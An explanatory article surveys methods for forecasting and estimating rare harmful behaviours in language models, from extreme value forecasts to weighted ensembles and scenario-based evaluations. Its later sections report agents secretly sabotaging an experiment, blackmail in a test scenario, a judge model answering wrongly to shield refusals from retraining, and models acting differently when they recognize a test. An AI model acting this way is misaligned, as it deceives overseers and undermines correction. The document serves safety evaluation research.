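In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tried to predict failures that would appear only when a model received far more queries than anyone had tested. Their method uses the elicitation probability of each test query, which can reveal a risk even if every sampled response was harmless. It has four steps:

1. Draw some queries at random from the expected kind of use and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
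2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to predict the score that one query in n will exceed: Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The slope a is negative, so the predicted score rises with n. (The paper's formula has the opposite sign for b, which doesn't follow from the line above it.) The forecast for the largest elicitation probability among n queries is exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

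The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, these values follow one of three standard patterns as the sample grows. The researchers assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, which gives a straight line on this scale.

For example, suppose the largest elicitation probability is one in a billion among 100 queries and one in a million among 1,000. The value of −log p has fallen by a third, and the line implies that each further tenfold increase in queries will lower the remaining value by a third.

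| Number of queries | −log p for the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.7 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |

A tester who sampled one response to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly see nothing wrong.

### How accurate the forecasts were

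The main experiments used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers tested two Claude models from 2024 and the same models before safety training. In most tests, the elicitation probability was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could compute without sampling. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the actual worst query among 10,000 to 90,000.

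The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The paper's introduction gives 86%, but that figure covers only forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. On average, forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of them were off by less than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average. Some of those misses hardly matter, because the plots include probabilities as low as 10⁻⁴⁰.

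A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

Anthropic's researchers also forecast the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once:

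1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance that at least one query elicits the behavior can be high even if no single query is very likely to. With 500,000 queries, each with a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting it, the overall chance is over 99%. Forecasts of this overall chance from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

One fixed sentence doesn't cover other wordings of the same information. In a smaller, more realistic test, the researchers therefore sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a key word. Forecasts of the largest elicitation probability were off by 0.17 on average, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether it would exceed 0.5.

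Another experiment used multiple-choice questions about behavior such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with 100,000 system prompts. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. Developers most need a forecast when no test prompt has made the harmful answer the more likely one. In those cases, the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the bell curve.

The forecasts can also help a red-teamer with a fixed budget decide whether to use a small model to write many queries or a larger one to write fewer, better ones. Following the forecasts led to the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

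Like the zero-failure bound, this method needs queries drawn at random from the same source as future ones. Queries that a search selected for high scores would distort the line. The researchers tested forecasts only up to about 1,000 times as many queries, so the method's accuracy for billions of real messages is unknown.

### Estimating small probabilities with fewer samples

Without the shortcut of a fixed sentence, the method's first step takes around a million responses to see even one failure with a probability of one in a million. Three papers from 2026 try to reduce that number for a single prompt. In April, Angell and colleagues sampled from an altered version of the target that fails more often, then corrected for the alteration. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, from September, also sampled from an altered model but improved it over many rounds of training. *Weighted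 Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, by Liu, Didier and colleagues in October, left the target unchanged and used more of its samples on partial responses that seemed to be heading toward a failure.

| Method | Best reported saving over plain sampling | Weakest reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Steered model (Angell and colleagues) | 10 to 20 times fewer samples | Little or no gain for common failures |
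| Iterative training (*Iterative Unalignment*) | Over 800 times less compute, on average, for words with a probability below 1 in 10 million | About 146 times more compute for three words in any order, with a probability of 1 in 152 |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | 2.2 times fewer samples | 2.6 times more samples with the harm score as the only guide |

These savings aren't directly comparable, because the papers used different models and different kinds of failure.

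### Sampling from a steered model

Angell and colleagues steer the target with a fixed pattern that they get by comparing its internal activity on harmful and harmless examples. They correct for the steering with importance sampling, the reweighting that also underlies the propensity bound. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

Their results show how misleading a single response can be. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B without any jailbreak. When the model always chose its most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

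Rewording a request also changed the probabilities by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading prejudice, the elicitation probability on Phi-4 was about one in a million, but for the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings it was 19%. An accurate estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor predictor of the probability for other wordings of the same request.

The comparison with plain sampling uses 10,000 samples per request, so it can't verify probabilities much below one in 10,000. For one request, the method estimated the probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 at five in a trillion, which is too low to check with any feasible amount of plain sampling.

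### Why altered models need a progress score

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* tested much rarer events, with probabilities down to one in a billion, but used simple events so that the estimates could be checked. In most cases, the event was a certain word appearing in a short text by GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The word's probability at each step gives a precise reference value, even if the word never appears in a sample.

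The same probability also guides training. A yes-or-no record of whether the word appeared would be too sparse a reward, so the method needs a separate score that rises as the altered model gets closer to the event. If the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and deleting important data, the paper suggests scoring a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command. This score is another shaping heuristic that someone has to write.

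A bad score can make the estimate too low without any warning. Suppose a failure can happen in two equally likely ways, and the score detects only one. Training makes that one common in the altered model but may leave the other extremely rare. If so, nearly every run will miss the second way and give an estimate of about half the true probability, so comparing runs won't reveal the error.

The method did much worse on events that required several words. It reduced compute by at most a factor of 35 for three words in a fixed order and a factor of 11 for three words in any order. Training the altered model takes a fixed amount of compute, so plain sampling used less compute for events more common than about one in 10,000.

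### Splitting and weighted ensembles

Splitting turns one very rare event into a series of more common ones. If a response has to pass six levels on the way to a failure, and one in ten of the responses that reach each level pass it, the overall probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. A program can estimate the probability of passing each level from a modest number of samples by copying the responses that pass and continuing from those copies.

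A weighted ensemble is a more flexible version that researchers first developed for simulating molecules. Liu and colleagues start many responses at once, with equal weights that add up to 1. At regular intervals, the program sorts the partial responses into groups, gives each group about the same number of copies, and divides the group's total weight among them.

Suppose there are eight partial responses with a weight of 1/8 each, and only one looks promising. The program keeps four of the other seven, with a weight of 7/32 each, and makes four copies of the promising one, with a weight of 1/32 each. If two of those copies end in a failure and nothing else does, the estimated failure probability is 2/32. Go-Explore also returns to promising states and searches onward from them, but it doesn't track weights, so its results don't give a failure rate.

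The estimate is correct on average no matter how the program groups the responses. But if the groups don't separate promising responses from ordinary ones, the estimate varies so much that plain sampling is better. This happened when Liu and colleagues grouped partial responses by harm score alone. A story that will turn toxic may start out like any other, so early scores contain little information about how it will end. Their best version first grouped responses by the model's internal activity and switched to the harm score later.

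They tested this on short stories, of which 1.24 in 100,000 had toxic endings. Even for the best version, the spread between runs was larger than the probability being estimated. The paper reports that some versions came within 1% to 4% of the true value on average, but its reference value is based on about 13 toxic stories in a million samples and could easily be off by a quarter. In the same test, estimates from Angell and colleagues' method varied slightly more than estimates from plain sampling would have with the same number of samples, so their 10- to 20-fold saving may not carry over to other tasks.

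Weighted ensembles have an advantage when evaluators change their definition of a failure. Liu and colleagues reused their samples after lowering the threshold for toxicity. The best ensembles gave estimates within about 2% of the new reference value, while estimates from the two methods that sample from an altered distribution were about 60% too low. Those two methods had concentrated on the original kind of failure, so they had few samples of the newly included kind.

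### Estimating from a model's internals

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center posed the related problem of estimating how often inputs from a known source would lead a model to produce a certain word. In their version, the model always gives its most probable output. A search can look for such inputs and correct for how unlikely they are. But if it finds none, the estimate is zero, which wrongly treats an empty search as proof of safety.

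Their alternative estimates the probability from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, so nobody needs to find an input that causes the failure. As Parulekar and Liu (2026) describe in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, the method splits the activity for each input into a part that favors the target word and a remainder, then combines every part with every remainder. With 10,000 inputs, this gives 100 million artificial combinations, and the estimate is based on how many of them would produce the word.

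The weakness is that the two parts may not be independent, so some combinations could never occur in the real model. According to Parulekar and Liu, the result is usually an overestimate. In Wu and Hilton's own tests, searching for inputs was more accurate overall.

Parulekar and Liu instead apply splitting to the model's internal activity, moving step by step toward states that would produce the word. Their estimates were less biased than Wu and Hilton's in models with one and four layers, and about equally good in models with two. The older method could still score better when the scoring heavily penalized underestimates, because it tends to overestimate. For a catastrophic failure, overestimating the risk may well be safer than underestimating it. All of this work concerns single words in very small models, so estimating the risk of a harmful plan in a large model is still a distant goal.

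### Measuring a named behavior with Bloom

Evaluators often want a rate for a general behavior, such as sycophancy, rather than for one prompt. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that writes its own tests from a description of the behavior. One language model works out what the description covers, then invents scenarios that might bring the behavior out. Another simulates the user and any tools, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The reported rate is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

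Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviors in 16 models, using three sets of 100 conversations for each pairing of model and behavior. They also tested whether the tool could distinguish ordinary models from models instructed to misbehave, and it did for nine of ten behaviors. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the instructed one.

Bloom's rates describe its own scenarios, not real use. The model that plays the user tries to bring out the behavior and may stop once it succeeds. The rates also depend on how skilled that model is. When most models played the user, a model that becomes increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation scored about six points away from the ordinary model, but with GPT-5 the gap was only one point. Changing how much the evaluating model reasoned also changed the ranking of four Claude models on favoritism toward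 themselves, although the least biased model stayed the same. Gupta and colleagues recommend always reporting a rate with the settings that produced it.

### Rates from scenarios tuned to one model

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, published by Anthropic, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) described several cases in which AI agents behaved badly in simulations. They ran each scenario 20 times per model but warned against using the results to rank models, because they had repeatedly revised the scenarios while testing them on certain models. The details therefore suited those models' weaknesses.

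In one scenario, an agent objects to an experiment it has to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, while ten of the other eleven models never did. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two main models the team used to develop the scenario, so a different version might have revealed the same behavior in another model. Even without that problem, a model with no failures in 20 runs could have a true failure rate of up to 14%.

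Choosing the most striking scenario also inflates its measured failure rate through luck. Suppose a team tries 50 scenarios, each with a true failure rate of 10%, and runs each one 20 times. There is an 89% chance that at least one scenario will show a failure rate of 25% or more. Measuring the rate again with new runs of the chosen scenario would correct for luck but not for tuning.

The judge can also bias a rate. Lynch and colleagues gave Claude models 18 transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction for ethical reasons, and asked whether that model had followed the instruction. When the prompt warned that answering "no", the correct answer, would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview answered wrongly 86% of the time. When the prompt gave the same warning about answering "yes", it answered wrongly 17% of the time. The team had picked transcripts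 about values that Claude models tend to defend, so these error rates are probably unusually high. A stricter definition of following an instruction reduced the 86% to 7%, mostly because the model then declined to answer.

### When a model recognizes the test

A model may behave differently when it internally represents a situation as a test. In an earlier scenario that gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a chance to blackmail someone, its blackmail rate was 0%, but the rate rose to about 7% when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognizing a test. The suppression may have had other effects on the model, but the result suggests that the 0% rate was partly due to the model recognizing the test.

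The bias could also make a model look more dangerous. In 12 of its 20 runs of the experiment scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly interfered in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, but these numbers are too small to establish a difference. Leaving out runs in which a model mentions a test doesn't remove the bias, because a model can recognize a test without saying so.

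The same bias can undermine the zero-failure bound. If a model recognizes most of the 10,000 tests as tests, the bound of 3 in 10,000 applies to its behavior in tests and may not hold in real use. Measuring real conversations would avoid this problem. Anthropic's researchers suggest tracking the largest elicitation probability among the queries a released model receives and updating the forecast as more queries arrive, but this can only begin once people are using the model.
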